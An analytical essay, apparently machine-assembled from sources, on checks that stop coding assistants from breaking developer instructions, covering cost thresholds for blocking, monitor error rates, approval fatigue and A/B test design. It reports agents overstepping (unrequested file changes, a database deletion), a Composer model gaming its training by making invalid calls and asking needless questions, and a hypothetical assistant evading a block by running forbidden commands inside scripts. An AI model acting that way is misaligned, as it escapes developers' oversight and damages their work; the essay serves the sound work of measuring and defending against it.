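The mildest measure is a reminder, which repeats an instruction at the start of a task or just before a relevant step. A reminder doesn't block any action, so it raises no false alarms, but it helps only if the assistant would follow the rule once it noticed it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, quoting a project's rule made assistants disclose their involvement more often but hardly ever made them decline a banned contribution.

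A check on finished code runs after the assistant has edited the files and before anyone merges them. A false alarm causes a needless rewrite. The check works for naming rules and forbidden imports, but it comes too late for a command that has already deleted something.

A question is a request for the user to approve an action before the assistant takes it. A false alarm takes up the user's attention, and the assistant waits for an answer, which can hold up an overnight run until morning. If the developer has written "ask me before installing packages", asking before an install follows that instruction and can't be a false alarm.

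A block stops the action outright. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code usually needs only one retry after a wrong block, because it finds another way to continue. A wrong block does much more harm when there is no other way to do the task.

Many checks focus more on dangerous actions than on the developer's instructions. Blocking the PocketOS deletion would have counted as a false alarm as defined here, because no verifiable instruction forbade the deletion, though no one at PocketOS would have objected to the block. A team that uses one check to catch both dangerous actions and broken instructions should score it separately on each.

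### When stopping an action pays

Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are violations. A check that catches 80% of violations and wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,900 actions prevents 80 violations and raises 99 false alarms. If it wrongly stops only 0.1%, it raises about 10 false alarms.

Whether 99 false alarms are too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, a the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a violation that goes ahead. Stopping the action costs (1 − p) × a on average, and letting it run costs p × b. Stopping is cheaper when

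p × b > (1 − p) × a

which rearranges to

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If a false alarm wastes 1 minute and a violation wastes 30, stopping an action saves time on average when the chance of a violation is above 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. An action that is 95% likely to be fine is therefore worth stopping. This threshold assumes that stopping a real violation takes no time and always prevents it.

The next table applies different costs to the same invented 10,000 actions. A false alarm costs 1 minute throughout.

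| Cost of one violation | No check | 80% caught, 1% wrongly stopped | 80% caught, 0.1% wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 min | 119 min | 30 min |
| 30 minutes | 3,000 min | 699 min | 610 min |
| 40 hours | 240,000 min | 48,099 min | 48,010 min |

When a violation wastes only as much time as a false alarm, the less accurate check is worse than no check. When each violation wastes 30 minutes, either check prevents most of the lost time, and a tenfold cut in false alarms saves only another 89 minutes. Catching 90% of violations instead of 80% would save another 300 minutes. The best detector for counting rare violations, where false positives matter most, may therefore not be the best for preventing them.

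Irreversible actions need a lower threshold than style rules because b is so much larger. A badly named variable takes a minute or two to fix, and a linter or reviewer can still catch it before the merge. At 2 minutes per violation, the threshold is 33%. If a deleted database takes 40 hours to recover from, the threshold is about 0.04%. No detector can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.02% from one of 0.06%, so it makes more sense to withhold permission for such actions than to judge each case.

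A team can also raise the threshold by making the action reversible. If a restore cuts the time lost to a deletion from 40 hours to 30 minutes, the threshold rises from 0.04% back to 3%, and the check can let many more legitimate deletions through. Railway makes deletions reversible by delaying them for 48 hours.

Most checks can be made stricter or more lenient. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the effect of each setting, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical one. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the check stops nothing, to the top right, where it stops everything. For a useful check, it rises steeply while the check is catching obvious violations, then flattens because each further violation caught brings more false alarms.

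Anthropic has published error rates for two versions of a check that looks for dangerous actions. A strict version wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The shipped version wrongly stopped 0.4% and missed 17%. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, the strict version would prevent about 93 violations and raise about 840 false alarms, while the shipped version would prevent 83 and raise about 40.

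The strict version prevents ten more violations but raises 800 more false alarms. If a false alarm takes a person 1 minute and a violation takes 30, the strict version saves about 310 minutes and wastes 800. But if the assistant handles each false alarm in ten seconds, the extra false alarms take only about 135 minutes, and the strict version is the better choice. The right setting therefore depends on whether a person or the assistant handles false alarms.

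The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so a measured 17% is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they may be easier to spot than the average dangerous action. The false-alarm rates are more precise because they are based on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if each action carried that risk independently.

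### Unrequested changes in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, from October 2026, measures how often coding agents overstep and tests whether a set of preventive measures helps. Four of its 11 metrics cover code: invalid syntax, a changed function signature, unintended changes to a function's existing text, and unintended changes to the code around it. Four cover files: creating, updating or deleting them without being asked, and reading too few or too many. Two cover unnecessary changes to the computer's setup and excessive use of resources. The last, called instruction following, records whether the agent failed to do the task.

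Only the last metric directly compares the agent's work with the stated request. In one example, the prompt told the agent to execute a function, but the agent just read the code and described what the function would do. The metric also covers agents that tried and failed, so it measures ability as well as obedience.

The other ten metrics mostly concern limits left unstated in the prompt. The prompts average about 19 tokens (words or parts of words) and typically contain a function's name and an instruction for what to do with it. An agent that also writes a test file does something unrequested but breaks no instruction. The file-reading metric is a partial exception, because some prompts include an instruction to use the repository's context.

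The researchers then built CODE-KIT, which combines 12 written rules with five narrow tools, such as one that replaces the body of a single function without changing the rest of the file. A language model picks the rules and tools for each task. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks, smolagents and OpenHands.

| Measure | Average of 11 metrics, smolagents | Average of 11 metrics, OpenHands | Task failures, smolagents | Task failures, OpenHands |
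|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| Written rules only | 13.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| All five tools, no rules | 10.5% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% | 23.9% | 24.8% |

The claimed reduction of up to 52% comes from smolagents, where the rate fell from 12.8% to 6.1%; the reduction in OpenHands was 32%. These figures are averages over all 11 metrics, and the file-reading metric alone accounts for about 43% of the fall in smolagents. The result is good evidence that CODE-KIT reduces side effects, but much weaker evidence that it makes assistants break fewer instructions.

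CODE-KIT reduced task failures in both frameworks, but its parts did less well separately. The written rules, which are a kind of reminder, raised task failures by 12 and 7 percentage points when used alone. The researchers suggest this happened because the rules required precise edits and the agents had only coarse tools. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the judge's verdicts on task failure matched people's only 72% of the time.

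It is also unclear whether CODE-KIT would help stronger assistants complete more tasks. The researchers did not test it on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, which failed at most 2% of tasks in any category without CODE-KIT and so had little room to improve.

They report neither running time nor token use. The closest substitute is the metric for excessive resource use, which flags runs that repeat failing commands or hit the step limit. The share of flagged runs barely changed with Gemini, but with Qwen3-Coder it rose from 7.0% to 18.5% in smolagents and from 0.2% to 19.0% in OpenHands. Cohen's kappa between the judge and people was about zero on this metric, so the increase doesn't show how much longer runs took, but it is a reason to measure time directly.

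The researchers did not measure false alarms. CODE-KIT mostly steers the agent towards narrower tools and blocks little, so it may have refused few legitimate actions, but a narrow tool can still hinder an edit that the task needs. The researchers also tested hard limits, using a system called Progent, and task failures fell slightly in smolagents and by 10 points in OpenHands. However, they wrote the limits for each type of task, knowing in advance which files it would touch. A developer who sets limits for a whole project doesn't know which files each task will touch and would probably block more legitimate work.

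### ContextCov's checks from context files

ContextCov, which Sharma first published in March 2026, addresses explicit instructions more directly by turning the rules in a context file into programs that check them. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense on its own and sorts it by what it governs. Claude Code then writes the checks, which developers can read and edit before using them.

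ContextCov enforces rules on commands by putting a small wrapper in front of programs such as npm. The wrapper blocks forbidden commands and reports which rule the assistant broke. ContextCov checks rules on code style by searching the code's structure, and rules on architecture by searching the links between modules. A language model checks rules that need judgment, such as a ban on using another component's stored data, but it can only warn.

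Sharma reads ambiguous rules strictly. "Use pnpm" becomes a ban on npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. He accepts the resulting false alarms because developers can override them and will learn to write clearer rules. A strict reading is sensible for an ambiguous rule about deleting data, but harder to defend for a package manager. The wrong package manager usually takes only minutes to fix, so the threshold for stopping the assistant should be high.

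To see how often the checks were wrong, Sharma ran them on the existing code of 12 Python projects. The 788 checks produced 5,435 flags. People examined a random sample of 384 flags and judged 318 (82.81%) correct and 66 wrong.

These 66 false positives come from old code, and they don't give a false-alarm rate because Sharma does not report how many compliant cases the checks examined. The checks that block are the ones on commands, and they run only while an assistant is working, so the sample presumably includes no results from them. Sharma also did not measure how many violations the checks missed.

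In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 worked on the same 300 bug-fixing tasks under three conditions: with only the context file, with feedback from a second language model, and with feedback from ContextCov. Both kinds of feedback allowed up to five rounds of correction.

| Outcome | Context file only | Language-model feedback | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no flagged violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
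| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The first row is biased in ContextCov's favor because its own checks did the scoring. An assistant that rewrites compliant code to satisfy a faulty check counts as improved, and violations that the checks miss are not counted. The projects also had no context files, so a language model wrote them from the projects' documentation and settings. Files written by developers may contain vaguer rules that are harder to turn into programs.

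The official tests for each bug are independent of the checks, so the second row is better evidence. With ContextCov, the assistant fixed 22 bugs that it had not fixed with the context file alone, and failed to fix 9 that it had fixed with the file alone. Extra rounds of correction don't explain the gain, since the language-model feedback allowed as many rounds but produced no gain. The difference is modest (p = 0.031, not adjusted for multiple comparisons), but it makes a large loss of task success unlikely.

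Tasks took 94 seconds (29%) longer on average, which adds up to about seven minutes of extra running time for each of the 64 additional runs that ended without a flag. Producing the feedback took 28 of the 94 seconds, and the assistant probably spent most of the rest revising its code. Some of those revisions must have been responses to false alarms. Sharma did not count them, but labelling a random sample of the blocks and warnings would have given an estimate. A team that labels such a sample can track its false-alarm rate as a guardrail metric, one that must not get worse.

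### Approval fatigue

Asking the user helps only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1% of actions were violations and Claude Code asked about every action, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%.

A better test is to plant a command that users should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

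Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers were working in an artificial environment. People may be more careful when their own projects are at risk. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering too many prompts, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Inattention changes the calculation of when to ask. If the user refuses a real violation only with probability q, asking pays when

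p > a ÷ (a + q × b)

With losses of 1 and 30 minutes and q = 0.136, the threshold rises from 3% to about 20%. In the invented example, the check that wrongly stops 1% of compliant actions would prompt the user 179 times and prevent about 11 violations instead of 80. Asking about less likely violations would add prompts, which could further reduce the user's attention.

Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem is common outside the laboratory. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to ensure close review. The sample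 was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Incident reports omit the sessions where nothing went wrong, so these figures don't show how risky either situation is.

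Too many false alarms can also lead users to switch a check off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Not all such choices reflect trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

Letting users set rules in advance reduces the number of questions they are asked but may not improve their answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or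 deleting something.

The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it stopped was 20 percentage points lower (95% interval 8 to 32), and it did not spend reliably less time. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Developers might choose differently, but an "ask" rule still leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt.

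An assistant can also reduce the number of prompts by asking the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual steps, although many of those rejections probably concern the design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval alongside "always allow" rules and automatic approval inside a sandbox (an isolated environment). It points out that an "always allow" rule quietly widens what the agent may do, and that a sandbox protects only if it is configured correctly.

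The cost threshold suggests that assistants should save their questions for actions that are hard to undo, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents said what would justify giving agents more autonomy, and more than half of their answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

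### Questions that break an instruction

If a developer has told the assistant not to ask questions, for example with "don't stop for confirmation, just finish the job", every question breaks an explicit instruction. This includes questions the harness generates, because the harness counts as part of the assistant. Tang and colleagues found such cases in real sessions.

Suppose the check in the invented example asks about everything it flags, and the user refuses every real violation. The check prevents 80 of the 100 violations but asks 179 forbidden questions. Adding the 20 violations it missed brings the total to 199 violations, about twice as many as without the check. The user may still prefer 179 unwanted questions to 80 lost files, so the count needs a breakdown by severity.

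Wu and colleagues note that a question interrupts the developer, but an assistant that continues on a wrong assumption can create work that someone has to fix later. When the developer has banned questions, the assistant can skip the doubtful step, finish what doesn't depend on it and end by listing what it skipped. If the context file includes "never delete data without confirmation" and the user says "don't ask me anything", the assistant can follow both instructions in the same way, by leaving the data alone and reporting that it did so.

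## Designing an A/B test on a subset of users

In an A/B test, a team randomly assigns some users to a treatment group, which gets a changed version of a product, and others to a control group, which keeps the current version. The team then compares the two groups over the same period. New models, new kinds of task and holidays affect both groups alike, which avoids most of the problems of comparing one month with the next.

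Suppose a team wants to add a check that runs before the assistant pushes code, installs a package or deletes something. A second language model compares the command with the instructions in force. If the command appears to break one, the harness blocks it and shows the assistant the instruction. Over two weeks, the assistant has an average of 20 opportunities per user to break an instruction, and it currently does so on 5% of them. All numbers about this check and its users are invented.

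### What makers of coding assistants have tested

Companies that make coding assistants already run A/B tests on their users. Cursor deploys two or more versions of its harness side by side and compares latency, token use, number of tool calls and the share of the agent's code that users keep. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) describes a test in which one group's agent could search code by meaning and the other's could only match text. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues used A/B tests to improve Cursor's Composer 1.5 model while training it on users' reactions.

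The most detailed account is *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by a team at Microsoft. The edits that Copilot proposes while a developer types used to come from three separate models. The team merged two of them, then added the third, and tested each step on randomly chosen users.

| Change tested | Main results |
|---|---|
| Semantic search in Cursor's agent (Jain) | Code retention up 0.3%, or 2.6% in codebases with 1,000 files or more; dissatisfied follow-ups 2.2% higher without the tool |
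| Composer 1.5 trained on users' reactions (Jackson and colleagues) | Edits that persist up 2.28%; dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13%; latency down 10.3% |
| Two of Copilot's three models merged | Time to display down 6.77%; output tokens down 58.93% |
| Third Copilot model merged, with changes to the editor | Dismissed suggestions down 10.06% (±9.85); time to display down 11.00% |

None of these experiments measured how often an assistant broke explicit instructions. The closest measure is Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups, which includes many complaints about other things. Cursor's two posts give no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

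Cursor tests instruction following on fixed tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of how well the model follows system prompts, user prompts, rules and skills, but the results section has no scores for it. The "online evaluations" in the same report are benchmark runs on a copy of the production system, not experiments on users.

Engagement metrics are a poor substitute for counting violations. Most of the candidates the Copilot team rejected in the first phase had faults such as misplaced insertions and duplicated code. The team's online metrics missed some of these faults, so it built 19 test cases to catch them. The same metrics could miss a broken instruction if the user keeps the code without noticing the violation.

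### A silent trial

Before the check blocks anything, the team can have it only log the commands it would have blocked. Suppose people read the records of 200 users and find 200 violations in 4,000 opportunities. Only 50 of the violations are commands. The rest concern code style, commit messages and other things the check doesn't cover. The check flagged 40 of the 50 commands. If blocking had prevented all 40, the violation rate would have been 4% instead of 5%.

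The team can also use the silent trial to estimate how many false alarms the check would raise. If each user's assistant runs about 1,000 harmless commands in two weeks and the check wrongly flags 0.2% of them, each user would get two false alarms. The check would prevent about 0.2 violations per user, or one for every ten false alarms. If a typical violation does less harm than ten false alarms, the team can drop or narrow the check without running an experiment.

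The silent trial can't show how assistants and users react to a block, so the team has to turn the check on for some users. An assistant that can't push may find another route that breaks a different instruction. Users who know about the check may also trust the assistant more and read its work less carefully.

### Why volunteers will not do

The team could release the check as an option and compare the users who turn it on with those who don't. But people who choose a safety feature differ from people who ignore it. Suppose the assistant breaks 3% of the instructions that careful developers write and 6% of everyone else's, and that the check does nothing at all. If 80% of volunteers are careful developers, compared with 40% of other users, the rates would be

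volunteers: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.6%

others: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.8%

The useless check would appear to prevent a quarter of violations. Adjusting for differences the team has recorded helps, but no database records how careful a user is. Random assignment balances the groups on average, even on traits nobody has thought of. The team can still use volunteers if it randomizes among them, but the result then applies only to people who would volunteer.

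Users should stay in their assigned group for the analysis even if they later turn the check off. Those who do are probably the ones it interrupts most, so leaving them out would make the check look more tolerable than it is. But keeping them in weakens the measured effect. If a fifth of the treatment group turned the check off, the expected fall in violations would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.8, and the test would need about 60% more users to detect it.

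### Session, user or organization

The team has to decide what to randomize. Assigning each session separately needs the fewest users, because it lets the team compare each person's sessions with the check to their sessions without it. But the sessions affect each other. A developer who sees a command blocked on Monday may reword the rule in CLAUDE.md, and the assistant may then follow the clearer rule on Tuesday in a session without the check. Session assignment also can't show how people behave once they rely on the check, because they can't rely on a check that runs in only some of their sessions.

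Assigning each user to one version avoids both problems for developers who work alone. Copilot's researchers did this, while GitHub describes testing new versions of its next-edit model on a small percentage of requests. Assigning by request is reasonable for comparing the speed of two models, but it is a poor way to test a change that users learn to expect.

Developers on the same team share repositories and context files, so the treatment can affect the control group, a problem statisticians call interference. If the check raises a false alarm and a treated developer rewrites the ambiguous rule behind it, every colleague's assistant loads the new wording. Suppose the check lowers the treated group's violation rate from 5% to 4%, but these shared changes also lower the control group's rate from 5% to 4.5%. The test would measure only half of the check's effect and would need nearly four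 times as many users to detect it.

Assigning whole organizations keeps colleagues in the same group, but it needs a larger sample because people who share rules and code have similar violation rates. With only a few organizations, chance differences between groups are also more likely. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, analyses experiments in which companies used different units of assignment. According to DX's *Copilot’s impact on productivity*, Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers, while a third company gave it to some teams six weeks before others.

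For the check on commands, the best unit is probably the smallest group that shares context files, which may be a single developer, a team or a whole company. Open-source contributors can belong to several projects, so the team running the test should put projects that share many contributors in the same group.

### The primary metric and its denominator

Before the test starts, the team should write down the one primary metric that will decide whether the check works. Otherwise, the team could easily find a favorable result by trying several metrics. The Copilot team reported 12 metrics for each experiment and tested 24 candidates without adjusting its significance threshold. With 12 independent metrics and no real effects, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Related metrics tend to move together, which lowers that figure.

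The fall in dismissed suggestions in the second phase had a p-value of 0.045. The researchers acknowledge that this result isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. They also chose the final versions using the same experiments whose results they report, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

Violations per opportunity seems the natural primary metric, but in an A/B test the treatment can change the denominator. Suppose users who trust the check start giving the assistant harder instructions:

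| Per user (invented) | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine instructions | 0.40 of 16 broken (2.5%) | 0.32 of 16 broken (2%) |
| Hard instructions | 0.60 of 4 broken (15%) | 1.44 of 12 broken (12%) |
| All | 1.00 of 20 broken (5%) | 1.76 of 28 broken (6.3%) |

The check reduces violations by a fifth for both kinds of instruction, but the overall rate rises from 5% to 6.3% because hard instructions make up a larger share. If users had given the same instructions as before, the rate would have fallen to 4%.

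Filtering the sessions can cause the same bias. For example, the team might analyse only sessions in which the user typed an instruction, since the others have little to violate. Users in the treatment group who trust the check may stop typing "don't push" before routine work, so the filter would remove those sessions but keep similar ones in the control group. The treatment group would be left with harder sessions, and the sessions in the two groups would not be comparable even though the users were randomly assigned.

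The choice of denominator can change how large an improvement appears. In September 2025, Cursor announced that a new model for its Tab feature made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures describe the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The feature improved by interrupting people less, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest a much larger gain in useful suggestions.

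Jackson and colleagues found a similar problem when training Composer. They discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Because these examples carried no penalty, the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In an A/B test, excluding sessions that crashed or ended early could hide failures in the same way.

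The main remedy is to decide which users and rules to count before assigning anyone to a group. The team can include only users who, in the previous month, had several sessions and a context file with at least one checkable rule. It can also save each user's rules on the day before assignment and count only violations of those rules, so that instructions added later don't affect the result. The team should stop counting violations of a rule once the user deletes or waives it, and should report how often this happens in each group.

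Subgroups can be compared safely if they are defined by traits that the treatment can't change. Cursor's result for codebases with 1,000 files or more probably meets this condition, because access to a search tool is unlikely to change the size of a codebase much. Comparing only the requests in which the agent chose to search would violate it, because the treatment affects whether the agent searches. Jain notes that the overall effect was small partly because many requests needed no search, but including those requests kept the groups comparable.

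Cui and colleagues report that they started with 1,746 people in the Microsoft data and excluded 208 who were not software developers, 16 who had switched organizations, and one who had used Copilot before the experiment. The treatment can't have caused prior use, but it could have caused a switch of organization if the switch happened during the experiment. Excluding 16 people out of more than 1,500 is unlikely to have changed the result much.

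The second remedy is to calculate an outcome for every assigned user, including those with no violations or no sessions. For the check on commands, the primary metric could be completed violations of the saved rules per assigned user over two weeks. Blocked attempts would be counted separately. If the saved rules cover the original 20 opportunities in the table, the metric falls from 1.0 to 0.8 violations per user.

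This doesn't remove every effect of changed behavior, because users who trust the check may delegate more work, giving the assistant more opportunities to break even the old rules. The team should therefore compare the number of opportunities per user between the groups as a separate result. If the numbers differ, violations per user still measures how the check changes what users experience, but the team needs a test on fixed tasks to find out whether the assistant has become more compliant.

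### How many users the test needs

The required sample depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. It also depends on how often the team is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a significance level of 5%, the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a power of 80%, the chance of finding the difference if it is real. For violation rates p₁ and p₂ and independent opportunities, the number needed in each group is

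n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 5% to 4%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,740

Opportunities from the same user are not independent, because some people write clearer rules than others and the same rule comes up repeatedly. If each user has m opportunities and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

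design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The test then needs about 19,600 opportunities per group, or 980 users with 20 opportunities each. Running it longer would reduce the number of users only a little. With 40 opportunities per user, each group would still need about 830 users, and no test length would bring that below about 670.

Detector errors increase the number of opportunities needed. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 3%, true rates of 5% and 4% become observed rates of 7.10% and 6.28%. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.82, and false positives add noise. With the observed rates, the formula gives about 14,600 independent opportunities, 2.2 times as many as with a perfect detector.

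| Assumptions | Opportunities per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent opportunities, perfect detector | 6,740 | 340 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within users, perfect detector | 19,600 | 980 |
| Imperfect detector, errors independent of each other | 27,400 | 1,370 |
| Imperfect detector, verdicts correlated at 0.1 | 42,300 | 2,110 |
| Imperfect detector, people confirm every flag | 23,200 | 1,160 |

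The third and fourth rows differ because independent errors lower the correlation between a user's verdicts. Real detectors tend to misread the same rule repeatedly, so the fourth row is the safer assumption. The last row assumes that people read every flagged case, about 3,100 across both groups, and remove the false positives. This review would reduce the required sample by about 950 users per group, and the rest of the example uses it.

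These figures assume that every user has exactly 20 opportunities. If the average is 20 but the standard deviation is also 20, the test with a perfect detector requires about 1,650 users per group to compare pooled violation rates, or about 1,970 to compare violations per user. Assigning whole organizations instead of individual users also raises the number. With ten users in each organization, a correlation of 0.03 between colleagues' opportunities, and again exactly 20 opportunities per user and a perfect detector, the design effect rises from 2.9 to 8.3 and the test requires about 2,800 users in 280 organizations per group.

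A narrower metric that covers only command rules needs far fewer users. If these rules account for a quarter of opportunities and have the same 5% violation rate, the check could cut that rate to 1%, and about 80 users per group would be enough to detect the drop. But this metric would miss an assistant that responds to a block by breaking some other rule, so it works better as a secondary measure.

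### Using earlier data

Some users' assistants break more rules than others before the experiment begins. If the team has earlier logs, it can subtract the predictable part of each user's result:

adjusted violations = violations − b × (user's earlier violations − average earlier violations)

Here b is the slope that best predicts current violations from earlier ones. If the correlation between the two periods is r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 980 users in the perfect-detector case to about 730. In the invented example, r could be at most about 0.69 if the two periods are equally long, because 20 opportunities give a noisy measure of a user's usual rate. A correlation of 0.69 would nearly halve the sample.

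The earlier data must predate assignment, and the team must collect them the same way for both groups. The silent trial can supply them if it covers the same users. Recent changes in a user's work will lower the correlation but won't bias the comparison.

Extreme users are another source of noise. In the Copilot experiments, the researchers capped each user's total of accepted and retained characters at 35,000 before averaging. A similar cap on violations would keep one user with 300 formatting errors from skewing the average. The team should choose the cap in advance and also report the uncapped total, since a session with hundreds of violations may be what the check is meant to prevent.

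### Testing the experiment itself

In an A/A test, the team gives both groups the same version and analyses the data as if the versions differed. About 5% of A/A tests should find a significant difference at the 5% level. The team can run hundreds of them with little effort by repeatedly splitting the silent-trial users at random.

A/A tests are good at exposing analyses that wrongly treat opportunities as independent. With 20 opportunities per user and a correlation of 0.1, such an analysis would find a significant difference in about 25% of A/A tests. Calculating one result per user and comparing the averages across users fixes the problem. If the team assigned organizations, it should compare results per organization.

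During the real test, the team should confirm that the groups have the sizes it intended. Suppose it assigns each user to either group with equal probability, and logs arrive from 1,190 control users and 1,060 treatment users. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 6 times in 1,000. Something is probably removing treatment users from the data, such as a crash in the check or people switching off telemetry. The team should find the cause before looking at the violation rates, since the missing users may be those who had the worst experience. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports no such mismatch in any of its experiments.

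Most of the Copilot experiments ran for at least a week, and some for two, to cover both weekdays and weekends. A test of a check that changes users' habits needs at least that long, because in the first few days people may read every block with interest, or be irritated by blocks they would later ignore. Comparing the first week with the second shows whether the effect is fading.

### When to stop

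A team that looks at the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will often find one by chance. With a 5% threshold at each look, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14% for five evenly spaced looks and about 19% for ten.

The simplest solution is to analyse the primary metric once, on a date fixed in advance. If the team wants to be able to finish early, it can plan five analyses and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. This requires a somewhat larger maximum sample. Stopping early for success also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the test ends when the check happens to be performing unusually well.

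Stopping a test for harm needs a different rule, because a team shouldn't wait two weeks for a precise estimate if the check starts blocking every commit. The Copilot team ended the tests of four of its 24 candidates early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. A team can set the threshold for stopping beforehand, such as a drop in task completion of more than 10 points.

### Judging both groups alike

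A model that judges the logs can often identify which group a session came from, because sessions in the treatment group contain blocked commands. It may count a blocked command as a completed violation, or rate a session as compliant just because the check was running. The team should remove the check's messages and any group labels before judging. The assistant's replies may still mention a block, so blinding will be incomplete.

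The check also shouldn't count the violations itself. If it does, as ContextCov's checks did in Sharma's test, the treatment group will look almost free of violations.

The detector's false-positive rate may also differ between the groups, as it can between versions of the assistant. Labelling 1,000 compliant cases from each group would measure that difference only to within about 1.5 points, which is more than the 0.82-point effect the team is looking for. This is another reason to have people check every flag without knowing which group it came from.

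Confirming flagged violations doesn't correct for missed ones. If blocked assistants start running forbidden commands from inside scripts, the detector might find only 70% of their violations, compared with 85% in the other group. With a true rate of 5% in both groups, the confirmed rates would be 3.5% and 4.25%, a gap that could be mistaken for a real improvement. People therefore also need to label unflagged cases from both groups, concentrating on scripts and other places where the detector could miss violations. Planting known violations in records from each group takes less work and can reveal large differences in sensitivity.

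### Guardrail metrics

An assistant that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so the team needs guardrail metrics to show how much the check reduces the assistant's usefulness. Jackson and colleagues saw this problem in training, when Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the researchers changed the reward, and a violation rate alone would have recorded that fall as an improvement.

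For the check on commands, the guardrails could be:

| Guardrail | How to measure it | Limit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | People label a random sample of blocks | No more than 3 per user in two weeks |
| Task completion | Share of requests that end with working code the user keeps | A fall of no more than 3 points |
| Interruptions | Questions and blocks that need the user's attention | No more than 1 extra per user per week |
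| Time | Average time from request to finished work | An increase of no more than 5% |

The check is turned off for the control group, so it can't raise false alarms there. The team therefore sets a fixed limit for the first guardrail, which covers false alarms, and compares the groups on the others. Every guardrail should include all assigned users. If the team timed only completed tasks, for instance, a check that makes the assistant abandon slow tasks would appear to save time.

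A guardrail metric can get worse even when the test finds no significant difference. In one Copilot experiment, removing a 200-millisecond delay cut the time to display suggestions by 8.9%, but the researchers kept the delay. Dismissed suggestions rose by an estimated 14.4%, with a margin of error of 25.9 points, so the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 40%.

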